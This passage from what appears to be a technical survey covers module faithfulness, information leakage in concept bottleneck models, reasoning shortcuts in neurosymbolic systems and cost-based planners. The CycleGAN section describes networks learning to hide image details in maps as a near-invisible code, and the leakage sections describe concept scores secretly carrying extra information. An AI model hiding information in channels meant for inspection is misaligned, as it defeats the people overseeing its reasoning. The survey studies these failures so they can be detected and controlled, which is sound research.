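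For the context-free versions, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out every word irrelevant to a given module before encoding the sentence. In one example, the context-free find module selected the llamas, while the ordinary one selected none, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and none of them were eating. Limiting the input raised the find module's own score from 0.31 to 0.38 without new labels, but overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

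A module may also take on extra work when the designers leave out the module meant to do it. Subramanian and colleagues tested this with DROP, a set of questions about written passages. To find the longest touchdown in a football report, one module finds all the touchdowns and another picks the largest number. Without the second module, the first has to pick the longest touchdown itself. When the researchers removed the sorting and comparison modules, their measure of unfaithfulness rose from 6.5 to 8.4. They also tested adding a module that could answer directly from the passage, bypassing the others. This raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised unfaithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5.

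Improving faithfulness did not always reduce accuracy. On DROP, extra training on the intermediate outputs cut unfaithfulness from 11.2 to 6.5, while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

Evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules, each of which does one reusable job, cope better with new combinations. Subramanian and colleagues ran three tests on images, using longer programs, more filters than in training, and pairs of modules that had never appeared together. Faithful versions did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. On text, they trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the intermediate outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, but it also gave the network more information to learn from, so the gain may not come from faithfulness alone.

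In another test Berlot-Attwell describes, a module network failed on new kinds of question even when it received the right programs. Its modules passed each other large blocks of numbers. A redesigned network whose modules passed only short lists of numbers was almost perfect on all but one family of questions. Passing less information may have helped, but Berlot-Attwell points out that the new network also shared weights between modules and gave each module the image, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

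### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two modules. The concept predictor takes an image and scores a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spur". The label predictor receives only those scores and predicts a label, such as the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray can correct that score, and the label predictor then predicts the severity again.

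Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. They graded knee X-rays using 10 concepts and identified 200 species of bird using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are black. They trained the two modules in three ways. Independent training teaches the label predictor from the true concepts, although it will receive predicted ones in use. Sequential training finishes the concept predictor first, freezes it, and teaches the label predictor from its output. In joint training, the shared loss is

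L = L(label) + λ · L(concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The results for birds were as follows.

| Training | Species errors | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the sequential model and the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues attribute this to joint training's ability to modify the concepts in whatever way helps the final prediction. Yet the jointly trained concepts were, if anything, slightly more accurate, so measuring concept accuracy did not reveal any such changes. On the X-rays, joint and sequential training did equally well, and both slightly beat the ordinary network.

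A predicted concept is usually a score between 0 and 1. Engineers can pass it on in several forms, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) lists three. Soft concepts are the scores themselves. Hard concepts are the scores rounded to 0 or 1. The third option is to treat each score as a probability, draw several random sets of yes-or-no values and average the resulting predictions.

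The bottleneck can carry far more information than the task needs. Naming one of 200 species takes at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, while 112 hard concepts can carry 112 bits. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so together the labels carry at most 7.6 bits. The predicted concepts do not have this limit. Fourteen yes-or-no values would be enough to give each of the dataset's 11,788 photographs its own number, and a single soft score with five decimal places could do the same. The data processing inequality therefore allows a lot of extra information through, and only the concept loss discourages it.

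### Measuring leakage

Leakage is information that a channel carries beyond what its labels say it carries. For a concept bottleneck, one common test is whether

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the predicted one and Y the label. If the inequality holds, the prediction contains more information about the label than the concept itself does.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if at least one of the concepts is. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and knowing concept 1 provides 0.31 bits of information about it. Suppose the concept predictor scores concept 1 as follows.

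| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | Either | Yes | 0.9 |

The rounded score predicts concept 1 with 100% accuracy. But the unrounded score also determines the label, so it carries all 0.81 bits of information about it. Parisini and colleagues divide the excess by the label's entropy, which gives a leakage score of 0.62 here. In their version of this example, a soft and a hard model had almost the same concept accuracy, although the soft scores contained additional structure.

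*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead measures leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the predicted concepts add about the label when all the true concepts are already known. By this measure the example above has no leakage, because the two true concepts already determine the label. Parisini's measure tests whether a score represents only the concept it is named after, while Makonnen's tests whether the scores pass on anything that the full list of true concepts could not have supplied. Both quantities are hard to estimate. Some of Makonnen's estimates on small synthetic datasets were negative, which is impossible for the true value.

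### Useless concepts that predict the label

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported leakage in jointly trained models and suggested training the concept predictor without access to the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this is not enough to prevent leakage.

The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and gave no information about the answer. They trained the concept predictor, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its soft scores. The label predictor was right 69% of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time.

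This happens because a network's score for a concept depends on how far an image is from the network's dividing line between 4s and everything else, and a 9 may well lie closer to that line than a 0. The scores therefore sort the images roughly by shape, which is a good guide to whether a digit is odd. This extra information was a by-product of using smooth scores. No training signal pushed the concept predictor to pass it on, but the label predictor learned to use it.

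*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) repeats the digit test and adds simpler tests in which each example is a point in a plane. The table gives the share of correct labels. Guessing would get about 50% right.

| Data | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Points, concept unrelated to the label | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Points, concept always false | 98.1% | 47.4% |
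| Digits, both concepts always false | 67.3% | 50.5% |

Rounding removed the leakage in all three cases, but it also discards real uncertainty. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, one class consisted of points whose concept couldn't be determined, so uncertainty about the concept was good evidence for that class. Rounded concepts scored only 51.9% there. The researchers therefore ran the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result and averaged the rounded values. This raised the score to 95.2% on the ambiguous points and left it at 50.2% on the digits. The method kept the useful uncertainty and blocked the shape information, at least in these small tests.

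Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that hard concepts always prevent leakage. They drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated the side on which an image fell as a "concept". With 100 of these meaningless concepts, a network could tell odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy from hard values and 92% from soft ones. Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, say that hard models cannot leak by definition, but they define leakage differently. A random boundary separates odd digits from even ones to some extent, so the concepts carry some information about the label (I(C;Y) is above zero), and using that information isn't leakage in Parisini's sense. Parisini and colleagues also train the two modules of their hard models independently, so the label predictor sees only true concepts during training and can't learn a code hidden in the predicted ones.

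### When a concept is missing

Leakage grows when the list of concepts omits something the label depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two of them were true. They gave the bottleneck only two of the three. When those two agree, they determine the label, but when they differ, the label depends on the missing concept. The true values of the two concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, which a network trained on those values reached.

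A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts exceeded 90%. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for the network that used the true values. The scores for the two concepts also contained information about the missing one, and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then added a third, unlabeled number to the bottleneck so that the model could represent the missing concept separately. The third number did not reliably encode that concept, and the scores for the two named concepts still leaked information.

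Parisini and colleagues tested the same cause more widely by removing concepts from five datasets, including bird photographs and images of skin lesions. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. They also found other causes, including a label predictor that can only add up weighted concepts. When the true rule is more complicated than that, the concept predictor does part of the calculation in advance. Raising λ reduces leakage but does not remove it, and very high values harm training.

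The damage shows when someone corrects a concept. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed just as accurate, but the other's accuracy fell by about 67 percentage points. The second model's label predictor had relied on small differences between concept scores, and replacing a score such as 0.93 with 1 erased them.

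### A photograph hidden in a map

Two networks learned such a code together in CycleGAN, an image-translation system. One network is trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps, and the other to turn maps back into photographs. The loss penalizes differences between the original photograph and the one reconstructed from its map. Another network is trained to distinguish the generated maps from real ones.

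These demands conflict because a street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, including trees and the details of roofs, and these can't be recovered from an ordinary map. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found that the mapmaking network hid the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people can barely see, and the other network used this pattern to restore them.

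An image can carry a lot of hidden information. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 color values, so the networks could pass on 196,608 bits by using only the last bit of each value, a change far too small to notice. The loss rewarded an accurate reconstruction and a convincing map, and a hidden code was a good way to get both, even though nobody had trained the networks to deceive anyone. Inspecting the maps by eye would not have revealed the code, but the implausibly good reconstruction was a clue, as the 69% accuracy was in the digit test.

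### Whether some leakage is useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept labels are expensive, and people rarely know in advance every concept that a task will need. It follows from information theory that the label predictor cannot be accurate if it receives only an incomplete list of concepts.

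Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the bottleneck carries all the information about the label that the input contains beyond the named concepts, and if each named concept stays in its own part of the bottleneck, so that a person can correct it without destroying the rest.

The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. It compared an independently trained model with a hybrid whose bottleneck also contained 500 numbers with no assigned meaning. The hybrid's training included one additional loss, which penalized the mistakes the label predictor still made when all 22 predicted concepts were replaced with their true values.

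| | Independent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the bottleneck | 22 | 522 |
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid also became more accurate when people supplied correct concepts. Several other leaky models hardly responded to corrections when the concept list was incomplete, as did the same hybrid without the additional loss. The loss probably helps because the true values overwrite anything hidden in the concept scores. The missing information then has to pass through the free numbers, and the label predictor does better if it uses the concept scores only as measures of the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes something similar, that networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions.

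These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct. They are weaker evidence that the hybrid is as easy to understand as the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species and found that 4.3 of the five matched on average, almost as many as between two independent models (4.5). But small weights can add up. If each of the 500 free numbers had a tenth of the weight of a top concept, and the free numbers and concepts all varied independently and by the same amount, the 500 together would move the prediction as much as the top five concepts. The free numbers do seem to matter a great deal, since the hybrid's accuracy lead of 26 percentage points has to come mostly from information outside the named concepts.

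Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. This confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. The independent model's 22 scores can't do the first, but they fully account for its answer, right or wrong. The hybrid's 22 scores account for only part of its answer. Someone who mainly wants accurate labels should prefer the hybrid, but someone who has to find out why a decision went wrong may prefer the independent model, even though it makes more errors.

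Parisini and colleagues found that a poor response to corrections proves leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out. They studied models that store two lists of numbers for each concept, one for when the concept is true and one for when it is false. A correction selects the right list. Because these models practice with corrections during training, they can learn to put more information about the label into whichever list is right for the image. The correction then improves the answer partly by selecting the list with more information about the label, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset. The hybrid is less prone to this problem because a correction changes a single number and leaves the free ones alone.

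Engineers can also restrict where leakage occurs. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no questions. They first build the tree from hard concepts alone. They add questions about the soft scores, such as whether the model is more than 80% sure of a concept, only where there are no more hard-concept questions to ask. A reader can then see which decisions depended on leaked information and how much it contributed.

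The defense is weakest where designers left a concept out on purpose. A bank might exclude an applicant's ethnicity from the concepts that its lending model may use. If ethnicity helps to predict past lending decisions and the input contains traces of it, the condition for benign leakage requires the bottleneck to carry those traces, and the additional loss rewards the model for using them. This is the main objection for a designer who built the bottleneck to keep something out. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts can violate fairness and privacy but regards them as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to answer the objection.

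## Fixed rules over learned symbols in neurosymbolic systems

In a concept bottleneck model, the label predictor can learn to use any extra information in the concept scores. A neurosymbolic predictor prevents this by replacing the label predictor with logical rules that people write and training cannot change. A network still learns to turn each image into symbols such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and the rules derive the answer from those symbols. The design suits tasks such as driving, where every answer must follow safety rules.

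### What the rules guarantee

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, reduce a real driving dataset to a small example, in which two symbols decide whether the car stops. A network receives a dashcam image x and predicts a pair c, with a 0 or 1 for "red light" and a 0 or 1 for "pedestrian". The rule K is that the car stops if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise goes. In DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, the network gives every pair a probability, and the rule layer adds up the probabilities of the pairs that fit an action y:

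p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over all pairs c for which c and y together satisfy K

Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, so "stop" has a probability of 0.92. Training compares this probability with the correct action and sends the error signal back through this calculation to the network. The training data usually pair images with correct actions but don't label the symbols.

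The system guarantees that the action obeys K relative to the predicted symbols. If the network puts all its probability on one pair, any action that would break K for that pair has exactly zero probability. This holds for every image, including those unlike the training data. But it doesn't ensure that the "pedestrian" symbol is 1 when a pedestrian is in the road.

When the network is uncertain, the guarantee applies to the whole set of probabilities, not to the most likely pair. If each symbol has a probability of 0.4, the most likely pair is "neither" (0.36), but the car stops because the total probability of "stop" is 0.64. Rules that mention only outputs, such as a ban on "stop" and "move forward" together, hold whatever the symbols mean.

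Some neurosymbolic systems don't guarantee that their answers follow the rules. Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty during training. An ordinary network then gives the answers, so it may break the rules on new images. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, and their answers can also break the rules.

Symbol grounding means connecting symbols to the things they should represent. A programmer defines what "pedestrian" means in an ordinary program, but in a neurosymbolic system it is only the name of a network output, and training determines when that output is 1. The frozen module 3·|z| worked equally well with a = −2 and a = 2, and wrong meanings can satisfy K for the same reason.

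### Twenty-seven mappings that fit

The road can be empty or have a red light, a pedestrian, or both. If the network always predicts the same state for the same true state, it maps each of the four true states to one of four predicted states, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The car goes only if the network predicts neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so the empty road has to map to that prediction. Each of the other three states can map to any of the three predictions that make the car stop. This leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that give the correct action in every state.

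Only one of the 27 mappings gives the symbols their intended meanings. The other 26 are reasoning shortcuts, which assign wrong meanings to the symbols but still yield correct answers. More training images don't help, because all 27 mappings produce the correct action for every image.

One of the shortcuts predicts a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never predicts a pedestrian. This causes no trouble in the original task, but if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to go in an emergency when there is no pedestrian, the ambulance will go even when there is one.

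| In the road | Predicted | Normal action | Correct in an emergency | Actual in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

The ambulance follows its rules but still drives at pedestrians, because the system predicts "red light" and "no pedestrian". Of the 27 mappings, 15 cause this mistake in at least one of the two states with a pedestrian. Another 8 are safe but make the ambulance stop needlessly at red lights in an emergency, because they predict a pedestrian there. The remaining 4 lead to the correct action under both rules.

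If people label the pedestrians in the training images, exactly these 4 mappings remain. They all detect pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they predict a red light when a pedestrian is present. Three of them still make errors in that prediction, which a later rule could expose if it depends on the light while someone is crossing.

The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the number of symbols. If M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of fitting mappings by Mᴹ. If a green light is added as a third symbol and the car may go only when there is one, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and 7⁷, or 823,543, mappings fit.

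Shortcuts do no harm if only the trained answers matter. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must collect a gem and a pickaxe, in either order, before it reaches a door. The agent can swap its symbols for the two objects and still play perfectly. The swap matters only when a new task requires just one of the objects, or when someone relies on the symbols to explain what the agent did.

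### Why correct answers do not settle the symbols

The same argument applies to any fixed set of rules. Let f*(x) be the true symbols in image x, f(x) the predicted ones, and β the function that turns symbols into answers. With correct rules and clear images, training reaches its best possible score exactly when

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x))

for every kind of image in the training data. If β gives two combinations of symbols the same answer, f can confuse them and still satisfy this equation, even with unlimited data. Shortcuts are therefore optimal solutions that the designer didn't intend, and longer training does not remove them.

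Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count them. Write g for a true combination of symbols and α(g) for the combination the network predicts. The number of shortcuts is then the number of mappings α that the network can learn and that satisfy

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

minus one for the intended mapping. This count depends on four conditions.

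- The knowledge determines β. The rule "red light or pedestrian" allows 26 shortcuts, but a rule that gave each of the four pairs its own answer would allow none.
- The training data determine which g the equation covers. Each missing combination removes a requirement.
- The objective determines what counts as optimal. A second loss can exclude mappings that the first one accepts.
- The network family determines which mappings α are possible at all.

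The count covers only networks that assign symbols with probability 1. For systems with probabilistic rule layers, such as DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues report a theorem that if this count is zero, there are no shortcuts with uncertain symbols either.

Their overview also presents an impossibility result based on how many combinations of symbols the rules exclude for each answer, averaged over the answers in the data. The rules exclude three of the four pairs for "go" and one for "stop", so the average is 2 if both actions are equally common. If the average is below the total number of combinations minus one (here 3) and the network can represent any function, some version of the network has zero loss on the answers and unbounded loss on the symbols.

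The loss on the symbols is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true combination, so it becomes infinite if the network rules out even one combination that occurs. An unbounded loss therefore doesn't mean that the network gets most symbols wrong. The theorem shows that good answers guarantee nothing about the symbols as a whole, but it doesn't show how often training produces bad symbols.

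A positive result by Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth covers tasks in which one network reads k separate inputs, such as the two digits in a sum. It requires that when all k inputs show the same symbol, the rules give a different answer for each symbol. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums. Testing whether two bits differ does not, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. The network can therefore read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still answer correctly.

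When the condition holds and the error on the answers is small, the error on the symbols is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error, where k is the number of inputs. With two inputs, an answer error of 1% could therefore accompany a symbol error of about 10%. The number of examples the theorem requires grows at least as fast as 1/εᵏ, where ε is the acceptable symbol error. With five inputs, halving ε requires at least 32 times as many examples.

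### Answers and symbols measured side by side

The theory shows that shortcuts are possible. To test whether training produces them, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using every combination of digits. They continued until they had 30 networks of each kind that answered almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these networks had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

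Processing inputs separately was not enough to ensure that a network learned the right symbols when combinations were missing from the training data. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can read two even digits that add up to 12 as 5 and 7 and still get the sum right, and the 16 pairs let it swap odd and even digits throughout. The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on the full driving dataset, which has 21 symbols and four possible actions. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

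| Task | System | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog with symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The symbol scores on MNIST-EvenOdd are far below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. Most of the sums are right, so the networks can evidently distinguish the digits, but they mislabel almost all of them.

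The driving result is less extreme. A network trained only on symbol labels scored 60.3 on the symbols, so this setup seems able to reach only about 60. Shortcuts probably explain most of the drop from 60 to 39, but not the much larger gap to 100. For some actions, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination of symbols whatever the true combination was. Its action score was also slightly higher without symbol labels, so a developer who looked only at the actions would have picked the version that predicted symbols less well.

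### Checking a task before training

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules and the data, so engineers can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this search as a puzzle. The unknowns are the names the network gives each kind of image, and the training rules limit which names fit together. The task has no shortcuts if the puzzle has exactly one solution.

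In one of their examples, a network sees images of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and must give each digit a different name from 0 to 3. The names for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the names for 1 and 2. Eight solutions, or ways of assigning the names, satisfy these rules. Fixing the name for 1 also determines the name for 2, which leaves two solutions, and then fixing the name for 0 leaves one. No strategy can always identify the intended solution from a single label, because a label has only four possible values and there are eight solutions.

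A quick test for a shortcut is to swap the names of two symbols and check whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, but there can be one even if every swap breaks a rule. Suppose three symbols are arranged in a circle, and the only rule is that each image shows the symbol after the one in the previous image. Swapping any two names breaks this rule, but moving every name one place around the circle does not.

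Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out all shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, though a shortcut is easy to confirm once found. Finding the smallest set of extra labels that removes all shortcuts is also hard in general. In practice, their program took less than a second on each of eight benchmarks, but it stopped counting at 10,000 solutions.

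The analysis found 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd, only one of which gives every digit a different name, and fixing the meanings of two digits removed them all. On the driving task, the count reached the limit, and the repair procedure had to fix the meanings of all 21 symbols, which amounts to labeling everything. But the driving analysis used only a few made-up examples instead of the real training set, so the full data may allow far fewer shortcuts.

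### Remedies and their costs

Each of the four conditions suggests remedies. The table applies some of them to the 27 mappings in the driving example and shows how many would send the ambulance toward a pedestrian.

| Added to training | Mappings left | Dangerous in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 15 |
| Reconstruction | 6 | 4 |
| Pedestrian labels | 4 | 0 |
| Emergency examples | 4 | 0 |
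| Separate processing of each symbol | 1 | 0 |

Labeling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but it can be very expensive. Twenty-one yes-or-no symbols have about two million combinations, and a flexible network may fit the labeled combinations and still misread the others. Large pretrained models can supply cheaper labels, but they sometimes get basic concepts wrong. In the driving experiment, labeling did not keep the left-turn symbols from collapsing into one combination, because annotators had wrongly marked them as absent in many scenes that allowed a left turn. If the system must also learn its rules, accurate symbols are not enough, because training can still find the wrong rules.

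Multi-task training uses the same symbols for several tasks, so a mapping has to satisfy all the rules at once. This is why adding emergency examples has the same effect as labeling pedestrians. In an experiment by Marconato and colleagues with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's symbol score was 0.0 after training on sums, 37.6 after training on products, and 99.8 after training on both. This approach requires a second set of answers, and the second task has to rule out the wrong mappings that the first allows. Sums and products together identify the two digits in a pair but not which is which, so some digits have to appear in more than one pair. The overview claims that the two tasks leave only the correct reading of the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, but reading every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 also gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20.

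Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network has to redraw the image from the symbols, which prevents the first from using the same symbol for different things. Reconstruction can't prevent the first network from swapping symbols consistently, so four of the six mappings it leaves are still dangerous. It also did not improve the symbol scores on MNIST-EvenOdd, where symbols can be swapped one-to-one. Redrawing a street scene well enough to force a separate symbol for pedestrians is much harder than redrawing a digit.

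Separate processing, also called architectural disentanglement, makes each symbol depend only on its own part of the input. This is easy when the parts come as separate images. In a street scene, the system first has to find the traffic lights and pedestrians, usually with an object detector. The detector must already distinguish them, so much of the grounding problem, along with its errors, moves to the detector.

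Combining remedies can work when each one fails alone. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's symbol score stayed at 0.1 with either reconstruction or some symbol labels, and reached only 1.9 with both. It rose to 96.2 with an added term that encourages the network to use all the digits equally often. The same three remedies may not work for every system. They brought Logic Tensor Networks to 98.5 but Semantic Loss to only 47.2.

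If no practical remedy removes every shortcut, engineers can still identify which symbols are doubtful. A method called BEARS trains an ensemble of five to ten networks that must all give correct answers but are rewarded for disagreeing about the symbols. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree on green lights. Averaging their predictions then gives high uncertainty for pedestrians and red lights and low uncertainty for green lights. This shows people which symbols to label, but doesn't correct them. Training several networks takes several times as much compute, and the method doesn't flag a shortcut if all the networks learn it.

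A single network often can't express this kind of doubt. Suppose its input shows a pedestrian, and the network has equal reason to predict "only a red light" or "only a pedestrian". If it gives each symbol a probability of 0.5, the rule layer treats the symbols as independent and assigns 0.25 to "neither". The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.75, and training penalizes the network for it, whereas confidently choosing either reading gives a perfect score.

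Some newer methods let the symbols depend on one another. One uses a diffusion model to fill in the symbols over several steps. It matched or beat BEARS in experiments that the overview cites. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds a prior based on an ontology, a formal description of how concepts relate.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) change how the rules connect to the network. They encode the rules as a matrix in which each entry refers to one specific statement, such as "these two images show a 2 and a 3". When a rule is broken, the error signal then goes directly to the outputs responsible.

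In one test, researchers removed all labels for the digit 6 and gave the systems a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 is, by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. Semantic Loss did this on all the rotated test images and recognized none of the 6s. The matrix method recognized 92.3% of the 6s in the MNIST dataset, but only 42.4% in USPS, another set of handwritten digits. An existing system, DeepStochLog, did better on both (97.7% and 56.6%).

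The matrix method also partly used the shortcut. It failed to classify 77.7% of the upside-down 6s as 9s, compared with 33.0% for a plain network without the rule. The training data also helped, because every unlabeled image was a 6.

In their second test, called MNIST-Half, the systems learned the digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three ways of assigning values to the digits fit these sums, and all three assign 0 and 1 correctly. The matrix method classified 41.1% of the test digits correctly, which is about what a network scores if it recognizes only the 0s and 1s. It reached 99.5% after the researchers added three more sums.

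Removing the shortcuts doesn't ensure that training finds the one solution left. The first added sum, 0 + 2, already leaves only the correct reading, yet the matrix method then scored 68.3%, while another system, NeurASP, scored 97.4%. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% throughout, which Takemura and Inoue attribute to shortcuts. But any network that satisfied the four original sums would have recognized the 0s and 1s, so DeepProbLog must have failed to learn the task itself.

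### Proofs about wrongly grounded symbols

Formal verification uses automated reasoning to prove that a system has a given property for every possible input. For a neurosymbolic system, engineers can state the property in terms of symbols, for example that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is 1. In the driving example, this property follows from the rules alone, both normally and in an emergency. The proof therefore succeeds for all 27 mappings, including the 15 that send the ambulance at pedestrians. For the mapping that never predicts a pedestrian, the property is true only because "pedestrian" is never 1.

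People want to know whether the car stops whenever a pedestrian is in the road. Proving that it does requires a second premise, that "pedestrian" is 1 whenever a pedestrian is there. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why the system needs a trained network. Verification tools may take the definition from another trained network, but Marconato and colleagues point out that if that network's concepts are wrong, the proof is about a different property from the one intended.

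Engineers can test the second premise only on labeled images, and the result applies only to similar images. If the network misses the pedestrian in 1% of emergencies that involve one, the ambulance will go in those cases despite the proof. The proof is still useful because it rules out mistakes in the rules and reduces the question to an error rate that engineers can measure. A payment limit in ordinary code doesn't need the second premise, because the code reads the amount directly.

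## Planners built from a world model, a value estimate and a search

Like the fully separated agent in Millidge's essay, a modular planner combines a world model, a cost or value module that scores the model's predictions, and a search over possible plans. It relies on its learned parts more heavily than a rule layer, which derives one answer from the symbols a network gives it, because the planner uses those parts to compare many plans and acts on the one with the best score.

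For example, a delivery robot might compare three ways to cross a room, with a penalty of 1 for each second and 50 for breaking something.

| Plan | Prediction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | Arrives in 10 seconds, knocks over a vase | 60 |
| Around the table | Arrives in 18 seconds | 18 |
| Through the hallway | Arrives in 40 seconds | 40 |

Planners that search using a world model and a value estimate usually carry out only the first step or two of a plan, then observe the new situation and plan again. This is called model-predictive control. If someone later wants a robot to be quieter, they can add a penalty for noise without retraining the world model, as long as that model already predicts how much noise the robot makes.

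### A fixed cost beside a trainable one

The best-known case for building a general agent this way is LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent in which a perception module estimates the current state s[0] and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts each next state from the last one and the action, and a cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states. The actor then revises the actions to lower the total. The cost of a state s has two parts:

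C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and training cannot change. It covers things like damage, a low battery or people in pain. TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Writing an objective is also easier than programming every behavior, and an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it when conditions change. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers instead train language models on good answers, but in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun objects that there will always be questions outside the training set. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University,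 LeCun (2026) adds guardrail costs that score every predicted step of a plan.

If a guardrail is only a cost, a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh it. The robot above would break the vase to save more than 50 seconds, whereas a strict constraint would forbid breaking it no matter how much time that saved. The lecture slides describe the guardrails both as costs and as constraints.

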